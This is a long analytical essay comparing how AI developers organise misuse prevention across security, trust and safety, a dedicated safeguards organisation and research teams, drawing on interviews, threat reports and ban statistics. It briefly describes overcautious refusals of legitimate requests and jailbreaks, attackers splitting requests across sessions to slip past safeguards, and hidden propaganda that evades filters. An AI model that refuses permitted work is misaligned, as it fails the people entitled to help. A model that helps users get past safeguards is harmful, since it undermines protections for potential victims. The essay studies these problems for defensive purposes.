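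Verified access works best when legitimate users belong to a recognisable profession. Penetration testers have certificates, employers and published work that an AI developer can check. Someone who claims to teach a fraud-awareness course probably has none of these. Asking everyone who questions a chatbot about scams for identity documents would be intrusive, and it would not reveal how they planned to use the answer. Anthropic's verified access programme changes the safeguards on hacking but not those on biology or other subjects.

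A company can also use this method without putting misuse prevention under its CISO. A September e-mail from Anthropic about the programme, posted online by a third party, was signed by its "Safeguards Team" (Anthropic, 2026). One e-mail is weak evidence of who runs the programme, but it is consistent with Anthropic's practice of handling hacking in Safeguards.

### How security staff see users

Moving misuse prevention into security would bring the security department's habits to the work, as well as its skills. Researchers have studied these habits mostly in organisations that defend their own networks, where the users are mainly employees, so their findings may not apply to an AI developer's customers.

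Kokulu and colleagues invited 57 people at 46 companies and held 45-minute interviews with the 18 who agreed, eight analysts and ten managers from six industries, including airlines, education and finance. Two researchers then sorted the answers into themes. The most common complaint, from 71% of the analysts and 60% of the managers, was that they could not see everything connected to the network. Some blamed their colleagues, including one analyst who said that employees "just throw some routers" together to get a network working. Another analyst had seen administrators ignore the guidelines or fail to report new devices. A manager said that false positives rose when employees did things they shouldn't.

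A participant at a university took a different view, saying that the lack of a full list of devices had "not been a problem". Each student was expected to bring at least four devices to class, and professors and researchers added many more, so nobody could list them all. After an incident, the security team looked for the person who had logged in instead of trying to identify the machine. An AI developer has even less control over its customers' equipment than a university has over its students'. The example suggests that security staff can work with users they cannot command, although it is the only such case in the study.

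Employees often have reasonable grounds for breaking security rules. Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014), in *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, analysed 118 interviews with employees of a large multinational company. They found people who cared about security but could not follow the official rules and still do their jobs. These employees invented their own precautions, usually without the security department's knowledge. Kirlappos and colleagues called this "shadow security" and advised companies to learn from it rather than suppress it, because the workarounds show which rules are unworkable.

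Studies of CISOs suggest why such problems may not reach the person in charge. For *Cyber security is a dark art*, Da Silva and Jensen (2022) interviewed 15 CISOs and six senior leaders between October 2019 and July 2020. They compare the CISO to a soothsayer who interprets a danger that senior managers fear but do not understand. In *Teacher, enforcer, soothsayer, scapegoat*, a conference talk about his research, Da Silva, who is a CISO himself, describes CISOs as both educators and scaremongers who stop people "having fun" while protecting the company from potential catastrophe. *Cyber security and the Leviathan* (Da Silva, 2022) draws on interviews with the same number of CISOs and leaders to compare corporate security with Thomas Hobbes's argument that people need a strong authority to protect them from one another.

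All of this research relies on interviews, which are good at revealing attitudes but poor at showing how common they are. The attitudes would still matter at an AI developer, because a customer who dislikes a security rule can leave more easily than an employee can. A security researcher whose legitimate requests Claude keeps refusing might switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run privately. The developer would then lose the customer and could no longer notice if the work turned harmful.

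Customers also want equal treatment. *Reconciling Tensions in Security Operations Centers a Paradox Theory Approach* (2025) identifies a persistent conflict in security operations between adaptability and consistency. Defenders have good reason to change tactics often and keep them secret, but a customer who has lost an account wants to know which rule they broke and whether the company bans others for the same thing.

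### Whose losses count

The more serious objection is that security teams do not usually protect strangers like the retired man. If the fraud succeeds, he loses his savings, but the company's systems keep working as before. A team that ranks incidents by the damage to its employer would put his case near the bottom.

OpenAI's programme for approved hacking customers protects the company as well as the public. If someone uses a customer's credentials in breach of the programme's terms, the customer must cover OpenAI's liabilities to third parties. Government bodies that cannot legally agree to this are exempt. The clause is weak evidence about the priorities of OpenAI's security staff, because lawyers probably wrote it and it gives customers a good reason to guard their accounts. But it does not directly help victims before harm occurs.

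Security staff can evidently learn to care about harm beyond their employer's network, and a company can widen their remit to include it, as Facebook did. Its security staff warned users whom sophisticated attackers had targeted, and others they thought were at risk. They contacted some likely targets directly and worked with the government bodies responsible for protecting elections. They also investigated political deception that did no direct damage to Facebook's computers.

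Facebook's example is less helpful for other kinds of misuse. The people it warned were mostly its own users, and protecting their accounts was already part of the team's job. The opponents were organised groups that, like the hackers the team knew, hid their identities and returned after a ban. A lone customer who makes sexual images of a classmate may not do either. Recognising that case requires knowledge of harassment and consent, and the skills needed to help the victim differ from those needed to trace a server.

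CISOs may also have too much to do already. Cambridge Judge Business School's *growing CISO role poses risks for companies* (2026) describes a report by Simon Learmount, who found that the role had grown so quickly it had become unsustainable. One CISO told him that "security, privacy, data, resilience, AI ethics" had all become one person's responsibility. Learmount wrote the report with ISTARI, a cybersecurity company that may benefit if boards worry more about the subject, but the complaint is plausible. An AI developer's CISO also has to protect the model's weights from theft. If a break-in and a wave of scams happen in the same week, the CISO will probably assign the best investigators to the break-in.

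The case for security is strongest for hacking and for organised groups that keep coming back, because security's methods fit these threats and its staff already know the opponents. To cover all misuse, the CISO would also need a formal duty to people outside the company, a budget that the company could not divert to dealing with a break-in, and specialists in fraud, harassment and child exploitation. Most of those specialists would come from trust and safety, so the company would in effect be building a trust and safety team inside its security department.

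## The case for placing misuse prevention in trust and safety

A company could give misuse prevention to trust and safety instead of hiring trust and safety specialists into a security department. The argument for doing so is that decisions about misuse usually require weighing possible harms to people. In the bank case, the reviewer had to weigh the danger to the retired man against the harm of banning an honest teacher, but did not need to know how anyone's software worked. A request to undress a classmate in a photograph, or to find out where a former wife now lives, calls for the same kind of judgement.

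In his 2026 Stanford lecture slides, Stamos writes that trust and safety has "decades of operational experience" with sociotechnical problems that the AI safety field "is just discovering". These problems arise as much from how people use a technology as from the technology itself. He gives no evidence for the claim on the slide, and he was teaching a course on trust and safety at the time. But he spent much of his career running security departments, so he is not simply promoting his own field.

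### How platforms learned to write rules

Most of that experience comes from social media. In *The New Governors*, Klonick (2018) used archived material, leaked rulebooks, and interviews with executives and moderators (the people who review users' posts) to trace how Facebook, YouTube and Twitter built their rules. Facebook's moderators at first worked from about one page of things to delete, listed without reasons. Charlotte Willner, a moderator at the time, remembered being told to take down anything that made her feel bad.

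Her colleague and later husband, Dave Willner, thought this could not last as Facebook grew. If you told forty college students to delete all racist speech, he said, they would not agree on what was racist. In 2009 he wrote most of a rulebook of about 15,000 words, which had reviewers look for visible features instead of making such judgements. He compared the change to asking people to delete photos with orange hats instead of photos with ugly clothes. Willner later led trust and safety at OpenAI, so at least one AI developer has hired someone with this experience.

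Vague rules soon caused problems at Facebook. It gave a group of new reviewers in India a list of visible signs that a picture was too sexual, but the list ended with a general instruction to remove anything that felt pornographic. Within a day or two, the reviewers were taking down pictures of people kissing with open mouths. An AI developer that told its reviewers to stop anything that felt like fraud would probably see similar mistakes and then train its classifiers on them.

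Facebook's test for threats of violence shows how a good rule can speed up a decision. Jud Hoffman, who managed the company's global policy, had reviewers look for four details: a time, a place, a method and a target. If a post contained any three, Facebook removed it and, where appropriate, told the authorities. The bank customer's request contains all four: tomorrow morning, the man's address, a telephone call followed by a courier, and the man's name. A similar test for fraud would let a reviewer conclude within a minute that the request was for help with a planned fraud, not for general information about fraud. It would miss a more careful criminal who asked for a script with the details left blank.

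Platforms also learned to apply their rules on a very large scale. Facebook's users flagged more than a million items a day, most of which broke no rule. According to Klonick, front-line reviewers handled ordinary reports. Their supervisors handled threats of violence, suicide and terrorism, and rechecked a random sample of the reviewers' decisions. Lawyers and policy staff at headquarters dealt with the hardest questions. Facebook often gave the same item to several reviewers, and when they disagreed, a supervisor decided. Penalties rose from removing a post to suspending the account for a day and eventually to banning it.

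Users could challenge some of these decisions. Twitter accepted appeals against any action under its rules, and YouTube against removals, penalties and suspensions, while Facebook accepted them only from people who had lost a whole profile or page. The platforms' record on appeals was uneven, but security teams have less reason to develop one, since the intruders they block seldom complain. An AI developer will get complaints from legitimate users it bans, such as someone who teaches fraud awareness.

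### What practitioners think good work looks like

For *Content Moderation Futures*, Blackwell (2025) held six online workshops in June and July 2022 to ask practitioners what they were trying to achieve. The 33 participants came from technology companies, universities and non-profit organisations, and had 230 years of experience between them. They listed the obstacles to good moderation, mapped how decisions were made at the time, redrew the map as if anything were possible, and planned how to achieve the new version.

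The participants agreed that good moderation follows stated principles, treats like cases alike, takes account of context, prevents harm before it happens, explains its decisions and lets people contest them. Several pointed out that consistency and attention to context conflict. A clear process needs clear-cut rules, which fit badly when communities have different norms. One moderator gave the example of a swear word that is unacceptable in the United States but ordinary in Australia.

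Blackwell recruited her industry participants mainly from people she already knew, and the group was largely Western, white and highly educated. Few were the low-paid contract workers who make most of the decisions. The six qualities are best read as the ideals of experienced professionals, who also reported that large platforms regularly fail to meet them.

How much of this an AI developer can borrow also depends on its size and product. *Content or Context Moderation?* (Caplan, 2018) distinguishes three approaches. In an "artisanal" company, a small team decides cases individually. A "community-reliant" company leaves much of the work to volunteer users. An "industrial" company has a large workforce applying uniform rules. Caplan points out that Facebook, which attracts the most public interest, is a rare type of organisation. A large AI developer resembles Facebook in its number of users,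 but its handful of biological weapons investigators work more like an artisanal team. Volunteers could do little, because they do not see other people's conversations with a chatbot.

More recently, Kelley and colleagues ran five six-hour workshops on generative AI between March 2024 and January 2025. Each covered a different type of harm and had eight to ten experts, drawn from companies, universities and civil society in 15 countries. Google hosted the workshops and employed four of the five researchers, which may have made some participants more polite about technology companies. The participants' expectations differed considerably from one harm to another.

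| Harm | What the experts expected from generative AI |
|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse | New images overwhelm defences built to recognise a limited set of known ones |
| Election interference | Modest change, because defenders were already struggling |
| Hate and harassment | More strain on a failing system; possible help later from AI that understands context |
| Scams | Large gains for both scammers and defenders |
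| Violent extremism | Gains for both sides in every stage from propaganda to planning attacks |

Kelley and colleagues conclude that a change that succeeds in one area may not work in another, which is a problem for platforms that use the same staff structure and procedures in every area. Anthropic hires by type of harm, which fits this finding.

The experts also had knowledge that AI researchers could use. One described extremists who hide fragments of their propaganda in generated landscapes so that followers recognise the pattern but automated filters miss it. Kelley and colleagues suggest that such experts should supply realistic examples for training and testing a model's safeguards. The experts could also point out where safeguards are too strict, such as when a model refuses every topic involving children and so can't help the people who protect them.

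Testing whether a model will produce child abuse material strains staff in a way few security jobs do. A participant who had done it described having to think like an abuser and then seeing the model produce what she had asked for. Trust and safety teams have faced similar strain for years, but they have not managed it well. One of Blackwell's participants said many people on some Facebook teams left within a year.

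### Private conversations

The most obvious objection is that trust and safety developed its methods on public posts. When Klonick studied the platforms, their staff rarely reviewed published material until another user had flagged it. The main exceptions were automatic screening before publication and a search for terrorist content. Other people can't flag a chatbot conversation because they don't see it. The retired man cannot report a telephone script he has never read. An AI developer has to find such cases with classifiers and decide how many private conversations its staff may read.

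The decision also differs. A platform judges posts that other people have written, while an AI developer must decide whether its own product should write something at all, often before the harmful use is clear.

This objection applies more to people who reviewed Facebook posts than to people who investigated fraud on eBay. TSPA finds no single pattern in how technology companies developed trust and safety, and some of the field's oldest work concerned sales and payments between strangers. The scam experts in the workshops stressed that investigators must not only read suspicious messages but also follow the money and the communications between accounts. An AI developer could use those skills with little change. A company building a trust and safety team should therefore look closely at which part of the profession its candidates come from.

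Practitioners complain that the field acts too late. Matthew Katsaros, a former researcher at Facebook and Twitter, told Blackwell that companies rarely prioritize work "upstream" of somebody breaking a rule. Joseph Seering, then a researcher at Stanford, said that companies call their moderation proactive if they remove a post before anyone reports it. He thought "proactive" should mean something closer to preventive medicine, where the problem never arises.

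AI developers have a better chance than platforms of preventing misuse before it happens. When a chatbot refuses to write a harmful script, there is no script to remove, although the customer may write one himself or try another company's model. Anthropic's work on spam before it released its computer-use tool shows that a team with trust and safety duties can also act before a launch. Some of the platforms' delays came less from the trust and safety profession than from employers who funded safety work only after a crisis. An AI developer could repeat that mistake whichever department handles misuse prevention.

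### Rare catastrophes

Misuse that might happen once and kill thousands of people is a harder problem, because nobody can refine a rule on biological weapons by waiting for a series of attacks. The platforms developed their rulebooks through huge numbers of past decisions. When policy staff noticed reviewers' mistakes, they added exceptions to the rules. YouTube, for example, once removed a video of Egyptian police beating a protester, then restored it as evidence of a human rights abuse and added an exception to its rule against violence.

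The platforms also wrote their rules for people without special knowledge. Sasha Rosse, who helped train Facebook's first reviewers in Hyderabad, wanted rules so clear that she could teach them to somebody who had never seen anything outside a village in the Amazon. That is a sensible aim for rules about nudity, but it would not work for a question about growing a virus, which a vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker might ask in the same words. Only a biologist could tell whether the answer would save either of them much time.

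Some people in the field do test for these dangers. An extremism expert in the workshops held by Kelley and colleagues had used jailbreaks to get advice on propaganda, bomb making, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But getting the advice does not show that it would work, and checking that requires a different expert.

Security staff usually know no more about viruses than content reviewers do, so the reviewers' lack of expertise is no reason to prefer a security department. Either department would need to bring in scientists. Whether scientists would do better work in one of these departments than among researchers is a separate question.

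### Influence campaigns and organised fraud

Critics also doubt that people who review posts can deal with governments and criminal organisations. Supporters usually reply that trust and safety has long employed threat intelligence investigators. Having investigators on staff is weak evidence that they succeed, so it helps to consider each type of adversary separately.

The reply holds up fairly well on extremism. According to Klonick, by February 2016 Facebook had teams that searched for terrorist activity without waiting for reports, and they examined suspects' networks of friends as well as their posts. Brookings' *Dual use regulation* describes platforms' restrictions on terrorist and hate organisations as often far more intensive than any the US government could reasonably impose, because the constitution protects free speech. This is evidence of effort more than success, but it shows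 that platforms have long practice against organised groups that want to stay on them.

Organised fraud is similar. Scammers have specialised for years, with some creating fake accounts and others sending the messages, and organised crime increasingly runs their operations. Defenders have used AI against them for some time. The experts in the scams workshop expected generative AI to make both sides faster and leave the balance between them roughly unchanged.

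The case for trust and safety is weakest on misuse by governments. Covert influence campaigns are a trust and safety subject, but a security team ran the best-known investigation of one, Facebook's inquiry into the 2016 US election. The election experts who met Kelley and colleagues also thought that state-backed attackers had far greater resources than defenders even before generative AI.

Influence campaigns are also easier to find than some other operations because propaganda has to be published to reach an audience, even if the people behind it hide their identities. A government's hackers can use a model to write malicious software without publishing anything. Investigators' experience with propaganda is therefore only limited evidence that they would catch these hackers, who are more familiar to a security team.

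### A profession turning to paperwork

An AI company that copied trust and safety today would get a different profession from the one that built the platforms' rules. In *The Evolution of Trust and Safety*, Citron and Waldman (2026) describe how the profession rose and how they think its character has changed. Citron spent years advising technology companies, and Waldman did field research on how such companies turn legal duties into routines.

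The history of trust and safety teams begins with Section 230, a 1996 US law that protects platforms from most liability for what users post. Jackson (2025) recounts in *Is Trust & Safety Dead, or Just Evolving?*, a review of a draft article, that the law gave companies no instructions on how to moderate. Companies worked out their own procedures, watched their competitors, and responded to pressure from users, advertisers, journalists and politicians. By the mid-2010s, the largest platforms had hundreds of trust and safety employees and thousands of contractors. Companies pointed to these teams when arguing against laws that would have held platforms responsible for abuse.

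Since then, companies have dismissed many of these people and removed safety features. Citron and Waldman argue that the field is turning into a compliance function rather than collapsing. New laws such as the European Union's Digital Services Act require platforms to follow set procedures and account for their decisions. Staff who used to ask how to make a service safer now ask how to satisfy the law, which can require different measures. Outside suppliers have grown along with this work. According to Tech Policy Press' *Online Safety Depends on a Growing Trust and Safety Vendor Ecosystem*, they now sell help with policy writing and regulatory compliance as well as content review.

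Jackson doubts that compliance is the main problem. He points to Meta's decision to relax its rules on hate speech and to Grok's praise of Hitler, and attributes such harms to companies that do not seem to care about the consequences. He also thinks public pressure and the threat of regulation produced many of the field's past achievements, so current politics matter more than the article suggests.

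Blackwell's workshops lend some support to Citron and Waldman, but suggest that the change began earlier. In the summer of 2022, before the largest wave of dismissals, Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado said that much moderation aimed at compliance and keeping companies out of trouble. She wanted companies to ask whether they were hurting people.

AI developers have legal duties too. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them adversarially and report serious incidents, as Stamos tells his students. Some legal duties are useful to users. A law that makes a company explain a ban and hear an appeal gives them two of the things Blackwell's participants wanted. But a department designed around such duties could handle the bank case correctly, with a published rule, a prompt review and a properly recorded ban, and still have no one whose job was to think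 about the man with the savings.

A company also cannot just copy an earlier and better version of the profession. Citron and Waldman themselves write that its practices grew out of corporate self-interest and did not always serve the public interest. An AI developer could still look for people who have investigated fraud or worked with engineers before a launch. It could give the regulatory filings to its lawyers so that these hires have time to investigate.

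## The case for a separate organisation, and the case for research groups

If either security or trust and safety took on all misuse, it would have to hire from the other's profession and bring in scientists. A company could instead put all these people in a new organisation, or give the work to the researchers who train its models. Anthropic's accounts of Safeguards contain much of the case for a new organisation, and OpenAI's explanations of its safety work contain much of the case for researchers. Both companies mostly describe the benefits of their own arrangements and don't compare them with others.

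### One organisation for all misuse

The main argument for a separate organisation is that it can act faster on what its investigators learn. Suppose the investigator in the bank case finds that the story about a fraud-awareness course has worked for dozens of other customers. The company may need a clearer rule, a better classifier and a check on every account that used the story. If policy staff and engineers work in other departments, the investigator has to persuade their managers to put this work ahead of their own plans. In a single organisation, one leader can assign an engineer to the problem the same day. That leader is also responsible for the result and cannot blame another department for a vague rule or a slow fix.

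One criminal's activity can also fall under more than one department. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French-speaking operator who collected stolen passwords and software keys on a large scale, which led to break-ins at several companies. The same person used Claude to develop an online shop for stolen payment cards. A company that sent hacking to security and fraud to trust and safety would have had to split this case or give it all to one department. At Anthropic, one threat intelligence team handled it, along with cases of surveillance, influence operations, biological misuse and weapons development.

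Safeguards also works on a model before anyone can misuse it. When its staff write policy, they consider the five kinds of harm that Anthropic lists: physical, psychological, economic and societal harm, and harm to individual autonomy. The retired man's loss would count under at least two of them, although he is not a customer. Staff then test new models with requests that plainly break the rules, ambiguous requests and long conversations. Other Claude models grade the answers, and people check the grades. Governments and private companies help test how much a model would add to an attacker's abilities in weapons and hacking.

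Anthropic has also attached researchers to this organisation. It announced a Safeguards Research Team to work on resistance to jailbreaks, automated attacks on the company's own models, and monitoring for both misuse and misalignment. The researchers work closely with the Safeguards staff who run the live systems. At the team's launch, Anthropic hoped this would give the researchers a say in which threats the company prepares for and show them quickly whether a new safeguard worked. Those hopes are reasonable, since customers will try things that researchers did not think of.

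### From a finding to a safeguard

An investigator's finding can change a model's behaviour in several ways, some much faster than others. Anthropic's classifiers are Claude models. Some work from written instructions alone, so staff can change them by rewriting the instructions. Others have had extra training for the task, so changing them requires new examples and another round of training.

A classifier can also change an answer during a conversation. If it detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, Anthropic's system can add a warning to the system prompt, the standing instructions Claude receives along with the user's messages. In a few kinds of cases, the system stops Claude from answering at all. For the bank case, a quick fix might be an instruction to be suspicious when someone who claims to teach a course pastes in a real person's savings balance.

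Changing the model is a more lasting fix. During training, a program called a reward model scores Claude's answers, and Claude learns to give answers that score well. Safeguards can ask the fine-tuning teams to adjust the reward model so that a harmful script scores badly. This takes longer, and even at Anthropic it requires work from another department.

Some misuse is visible only across many conversations. Anthropic therefore has a program summarise each interaction and then analyse the summaries together, which can reveal an account whose requests look harmless one at a time. This would catch a customer who asked for a fake login page in five pieces from one account, but if he used five accounts, an investigator would still have to connect them.

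Anthropic's cases of weapons development show the process from misuse to improved safeguards. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, and split the work across sessions to hide its purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but missed others. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and asked Claude within hours why it had failed. Anthropic banned the accounts and used what it learned from this and similar investigations to improve its safeguards. It has since launched new classifiers for explosives and weapons development. The Frontier Red Team, which is separate from the Safeguards team, built new tests of how well models do such work.

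The sequence fits the argument for a single organisation, but separate departments could have built the same classifiers, perhaps more slowly. The ban also came late, after the group had made a simulation toolkit that runs without Claude.

Other findings are harder to turn into a classifier. A Russian procurement manager used Claude to buy goods with military uses through intermediaries in China and Hong Kong. Each request, such as an e-mail asking for a price or a search for suppliers, looked ordinary. A classifier trained to block such requests would also block many honest buyers. Anthropic banned the account and added monitoring for attempts to open new ones, which is work for investigators more than for engineers.

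### Duplicated tools and missing authority

The most practical objection to a separate organisation is that it has to build or buy what the security department already has. Anthropic's May 2025 report on its stricter safeguards describes three kinds of work that security departments also do. The company vetted customers, including their information security, before letting them use a model without certain filters. It also offered rewards for universal jailbreaks, which work on almost any subject, and paid outside firms to watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks and leaked passwords.

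One incident can also concern both teams. In one of the hacking cases, attackers stole a key that a company's software used to access an AI model, and spent about three weeks using it to attack other organisations. The theft was a security breach at the company, and it left the AI developer with a customer account that was suddenly being used for attacks.

Supporters of a separate organisation can reply that security and misuse teams use similar tools on different information. Security analysts watch the company's own network, while misuse investigators read customers' conversations, which should be seen by as few employees as possible. The teams could still share a contract with an outside firm. This reply is more convincing for a large developer than for a small one.

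A new organisation may also lack the CISO's authority. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company manages severe risks, lists the people who may propose changes to it, including the CISO, the general counsel, the chief compliance officer and the heads of Safety Systems and Preparedness. The head of Intelligence and Investigations, which handles most abuse of OpenAI's products, is not on the list. A company can add to such a list at any time, so this is an argument for giving a new organisation formal powers at the start.

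Anthropic's record also includes a serious failure that a single organisation did not prevent. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, from May 2025 to April 2026 the company's classifiers against biological weapons did not cover its platforms for human feedback. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, where they rated or tested models. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the records of flagged conversations.

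Anthropic later had a model search everything those people had typed. It marked 1,197 conversations as high risk, but most came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clear misuse. Anthropic still concluded that other such gaps were now more likely to exist.

A security department might have caught the mistake, because its staff are supposed to know every route into a system. But most of the security staff Kokulu and colleagues interviewed had blind spots too. It is also unclear whether Safeguards was responsible for the feedback platforms. The failure supports making someone responsible for every route to a model more than it supports giving that job to any particular department.

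### Giving the work to model researchers

The case for research groups starts with training, which is how a model learns to refuse requests. Policy staff can forbid help with fraud, but only the people who train the model can make it recognise and decline such a request. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) divides the company's safety work into four stages, three of them before release: initial training on large amounts of data, later training that shapes answers, and testing. The fourth is monitoring after release.

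Researchers also have methods that nobody else can use. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes safeguards that keep a model from having dangerous knowledge. Developers can remove material from the training data, or use "unlearning" to make a trained model lose particular knowledge. In later training, OpenAI uses "safe completion", which teaches a model to give as much help as it safely can instead of choosing between a full answer and a refusal.

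Even the filters around a model increasingly come from research. OpenAI's *Research and releases* lists a classifier that reads a model's internal activity and helps to interrupt forbidden behaviour as it happens. Such tools can serve more than one purpose. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, covers protection against misuse and misalignment in released models under one heading.

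The head of Anthropic's Safeguards made a similar point about the skills needed in *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, a recruitment post written a few weeks after they joined. They called separating dangerous requests from useful ones "a hard modeling task". The classifiers had to combine the request, the answer and what the company knew about the account. The post asked for machine-learning experts and required no experience in safety. Supporters of research groups could argue that even a separate organisation ends up hiring researchers for its hardest work.

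Judging a dangerous request also takes subject knowledge. OpenAI sorts models into three tiers by how much they would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. A model reaches the second tier when it gives a novice meaningfully more help with a known threat than the tools of 2021 did. Deciding this requires someone who knows where novices usually fail. OpenAI says that much of the necessary information about nuclear weapons is classified, so even an expert on its staff could not study the danger fully.

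OpenAI told The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) that it has separate research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI that improves itself, all under its head of safety. It denied that it had disbanded its Preparedness team. The article suggests a reason to give each subject its own owner, which is that experts who sit with the engineers can get a problem fixed, while a central team can become a place where warnings "go to be filed". It also warns that nobody might see all the risks together. If a group broke into a laboratory and then asked a model to interpret the stolen biological data, the case would concern both the cybersecurity leader and the biology leader.

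Researchers are also present when the company makes early decisions. In July 2026, OpenAI merged safety and research under one vice president, its second such merger in less than two years (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told Wired that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches, according to Engadget.

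OpenAI does not leave all of this work to researchers, however. *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes OpenAI's "platform safety teams", which write the usage policies, monitor customers, enforce the rules and report what they learn to "upstream" safety teams. Investigators therefore have to pass a finding to another team before it can lead to a change in the model, and supporters of a single organisation want to avoid that delay.

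### Common harms and divided loyalties

A research group may concentrate on catastrophes and neglect fraud. OpenAI's governance framework covers severe harm, such as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A million frauds like the one against the retired man might cost victims more than $1 billion in total, but each would be a separate incident.

Researchers also give influence campaigns lower priority than they once did. In February 2025, OpenAI's list of severe risks included persuasion. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), revised that April, tracks only three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The governance framework covers harmful manipulation, but OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand.

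The reply is that these frameworks were never meant to cover everything. OpenAI's usage policies forbid scams, and the company enforces them with classifiers and investigators. This arrangement works only if the staff who deal with scams can get researchers' time when a model needs retraining.

Research groups may struggle to find people to work on misuse, because some safety researchers consider even severe misuse a secondary problem. One reader of the Safeguards recruitment post argued that preventing misuse at Anthropic would reduce the risk of catastrophe much less than work on misalignment, partly because attackers could use other companies' models. Another thought the main reason to work on safeguards was that the methods might help with misalignment. The Safeguards leader answered that one company's protections can push others to improve, and recalled Anthropic's influence on work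 at Google DeepMind. A few comments on one post are weak evidence about researchers in general, but people who hesitate to spend their careers preventing bioweapons misuse are unlikely to choose to work on romance scams. Anthropic's separate organisation does investigate such scams. Its August 2025 threat report, Anthropic (2025), included a romance scam bot and a shop for stolen payment cards.

OpenAI's advertisement for a researcher on cyber misuse, *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks*, raises doubts about the argument from subject knowledge. The advertisement asks for experience in deep learning and in building safeguards against abuse, but lists a background in cybersecurity only as "nice to have". The researcher would help design everything from prevention to enforcement. OpenAI expects colleagues who study attackers to supply some of the missing knowledge, and they could just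 as well work in a security department.

The last objection is that an employee who wants to restrict a model may have to persuade the people who want to release it. In the newsletter article *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, aidatumpoint points out that OpenAI's safety teams report through the new vice president to Chen, whose memo said that the company was training models faster and releasing them sooner.

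OpenAI can reply that a committee of its board has the power to delay a major release. The company also paused its largest planned run of one kind of training while it strengthened safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. But OpenAI linked those changes largely to the dangers of developing and testing models internally, so the pause is weaker evidence of how research leaders would respond to criminals misusing a profitable product.

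### Five questions for the evidence

The four positions depend on different answers to five questions:

1. **Who misuses AI models?** Organised attackers who return after a ban would favour security, and large numbers of ordinary customers would favour trust and safety. If the greatest danger comes from a few people with scientific aims, researchers have a stronger claim. Offenders who combine several kinds of misuse would favour a single organisation.
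2. **Which measures show that prevention is working?** The main candidates are time to detect, prevalence and researchers' tests before release. A measure is useful if it improves when fewer people come to harm.
3. **What should a company do first after it finds misuse?** It might watch the account, ban it, retrain the model or call the police. Records of how often offenders return, and how many victims a warning reaches in time, would help to decide.
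4. **Who can stop or restrict a product that makes money?** The best evidence would come from disputes in which safety staff wanted a delay and product managers did not.
5. **Do separate teams share what they find quickly enough?** If they do, a single organisation loses its main advantage. If findings regularly get stuck between departments, any company that divides the work has a problem, however skilled each team is.

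## Are the people who misuse AI mostly skilled attackers or ordinary users?

Most people who misuse AI are probably ordinary users, although organised groups are behind many of the most serious cases that companies have published. The mix affects how much a company needs security staff and trust and safety staff. Companies' transparency pages don't sort offenders by skill, so the evidence comes from counts of bans and reports and from individual cases.

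### Bans and child-exploitation reports

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 11.4 million accounts banned in the first half of 2026, far more than in earlier periods.

| Period | Accounts banned by Anthropic | Appeals |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 |

Misuse may have grown much less than the number of bans did. In August 2025, Anthropic described its bans as a response to breaches of its usage policy. By January 2026, its description also included breaches of its terms of service and of its rules on which countries may use Claude. The total could now include both spies and students who hide their location to use Claude from an unsupported country.

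Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026, about 11% of those appealed, up from 1,700, or about 3%, in the previous six months, according to figures that a campaign site copied from Anthropic (No AI Lockout's *Public Data. Public Sources*). Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more people, or it may have become more willing to admit errors. Users appealed only about one in 29 account bans, and someone who opened an account just to send spam has little reason to appeal.

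The child-exploitation figures are more informative about skill. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the US clearing house in the first half of 2026. In 12,614 of them, software matched a file to a known abuse image. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for new images, and 193 concerned grooming, trafficking and similar dangers to children. Uploading a file takes no technical skill, so most of these offenders needed none. But people who make new images or ask for written material may be harder to catch.

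OpenAI sent many more reports, 126,597 in the same six months, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. It had sent 75,027 in the first half of 2025 and only 947 in the first half of 2024, according to Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, a summary of an Ars Technica article. These totals don't measure the number of offenders, because OpenAI may send several reports about the same user or image. The reports cover requests for abuse material as well as uploads. OpenAI probably sent more reports largely because it has more users, and its transparency page gives no number of bans to compare with Anthropic's.

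### Who appears in the threat reports

Threat reports describe a very different group of people. In September 2026, Anthropic published cases of misuse it had disrupted since the previous December. They involved suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals, spyware companies, propaganda institutions and political activists. The table lists some of these cases.

| Type of harm | Who acted | What they did |
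|---|---|---|
| Hacking | A group linked to the Russian state | Targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe |
| Hacking | A Chinese-speaking team that included two undergraduates | Targeted about 50 organisations and searched for unknown flaws in security products |
| Hacking | One French-speaking activist | Took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions |
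| Influence | A French advertising agency | Ran about 70 fake news sites for paying clients, with little sign of real readers |
| Influence | One person in Kenya | Wrote political posts in batches of 50 and made them look spontaneous |
| Surveillance | A consultant to Mali's security authorities | Designed a system to intercept communications on every mobile network in the country |
| Fraud | Scammers | Ran a network of fake dating apps |

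Several of these actors worked alone or were still students, so "organised attacker" covers a wide range of ability. But almost all of them used Claude repeatedly for an ongoing project. A customer who asks once for something forbidden would hardly ever appear in such a report.

### The Chinese espionage campaign

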